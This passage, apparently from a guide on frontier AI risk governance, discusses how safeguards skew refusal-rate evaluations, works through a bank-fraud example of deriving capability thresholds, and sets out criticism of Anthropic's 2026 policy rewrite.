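The result also depends on which safeguards are on during the test. In its card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports agent tests run without the additional safeguards it uses in production. In these tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models tested, but Anthropic describes the cyber safeguards on the finished product as about as robust as those on Fable 5.1. A buyer who saw only the refusal rate would expect a weakly protected product.

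A single rate can also hide which restricted questions a system answered. A system that answers nine out of 200 has a rate of 4.5% and meets a limit of 5%. If all nine answers concern the most dangerous subject on the list, meeting the limit is little evidence that the safeguards are adequate.

If an organisation's capability figure improves when the supplier adjusts a filter, the organisation has measured safeguards and recorded the result as capability. The figure belongs in the safeguards column, with the date, the configuration and a breakdown by subject. The capability column should then contain either the result of a test with refusals removed or the words "not known".

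### Adopting thresholds or deriving them

An organisation could avoid some of these errors by deciding how much risk it will accept, then setting its own thresholds at the AI capabilities that would push risk above that level.

Organisations that adopt published thresholds instead benefit from the shared terms and expert threat models described earlier, and can compare results if they record the differences in their tests. The Frontier Model Forum says that setting thresholds in advance also makes it easier to hold people to account and avoids ad hoc decisions, though this applies equally to thresholds an organisation derives for itself.

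*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues for starting from risk. A risk threshold might state that an AI system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. The paper considers risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they directly state how much risk is too much. Their main drawback is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. The paper therefore recommends that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. It regards regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set the acceptable level of risk.

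A model can cross a capability threshold while the risk stays low, as METR thought plausible for Anthropic's July models. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build it, including their safeguards and how they test them. An organisation that knows a model has crossed a capability threshold therefore still has to work out how dangerous its own use of the model is.

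For common harms, an organisation can do the derivation itself. Suppose a bank's customers face 2,000 attempted frauds a year, of which 2% succeed, with an average loss of $3,000. The bank is about to introduce an assistant that fraudsters might exploit to learn about customers, and it will accept at most $60,000 a year in additional losses. In the earlier formula for added harm, *N* is 2,000 and *H* is $3,000, so the largest acceptable uplift is

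60,000 ÷ (2,000 × 3,000) = 0.01, or one percentage point.

An assistant therefore crosses the bank's capability threshold if it raises the success rate of fraud from 2% to 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the bank needs about 3,800 simulated attempts with the assistant and as many without it. This is a lot of work, but possible if software runs most of the attempts.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs. With 10,000 attempted frauds a year instead of 2,000, the acceptable uplift falls to 0.2 percentage points, and each group needs about 80,000 attempts. The bank has records from which to estimate *N* and *H* for fraud, but it has none for a nerve agent attack, so even an elaborate calculation would be guesswork. It makes sense to derive thresholds for frequent, limited harms and adopt published ones for rare catastrophes.

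Anthropic's 2026 rewrite changed the safeguards half of the if-then rule. Earlier versions of its policy attached a specific list of controls to each AI Safety Level. Anthropic now calls such lists "overly rigid" for future levels of ability and prefers to specify what a developer has to argue and which attackers the argument must address. One reason it gives is that a single company might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. The research organisation RAND describes its top security standard as "currently not possible" and expects that meeting it will require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its lists by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

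Critics reply that the levels were meant to be rigid. Mowshowitz writes that, for outsiders, the fixed levels bound Anthropic, because the company had to do what it had promised, even if that became expensive, or admit that it hadn't. Now it promises a strong argument and decides for itself whether the argument is strong. He thinks a company can always convince itself if the stakes are high enough, and he objects that the new policy contains no test that a model must pass before release. He sympathises with the difficulty of knowing every red line in advance, but considers it a bad sign if a company can't state any.

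Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports a similar criticism from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who objects that the rewrite abandoned Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow or stop if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied to Calvin's wider criticism with a list of decisions that had required sacrifices from Anthropic, including strict biological filters and a delay to Mythos. These are evidence that the company will make sacrifices for safety, but a commitment is meant to settle what it will do next time, when it may have to give up more. Anthropic accepts that companies may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment, and says that third parties should ideally judge the arguments.

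The critics' objection applies even more strongly to a small organisation that borrows these thresholds. METR and other outsiders examine at least some of Anthropic's reasoning, but probably nobody outside Larkfield would read a safety argument that its product team finished the week before a launch. Larkfield also has less to gain from flexibility. Anthropic has to plan for models that don't exist yet and defences that nobody has built, while Larkfield can already use all six of its controls. It loses little by committing in writing to switch off a certain tool after a certain test result, and by requiring an outside specialist to approve any exception.
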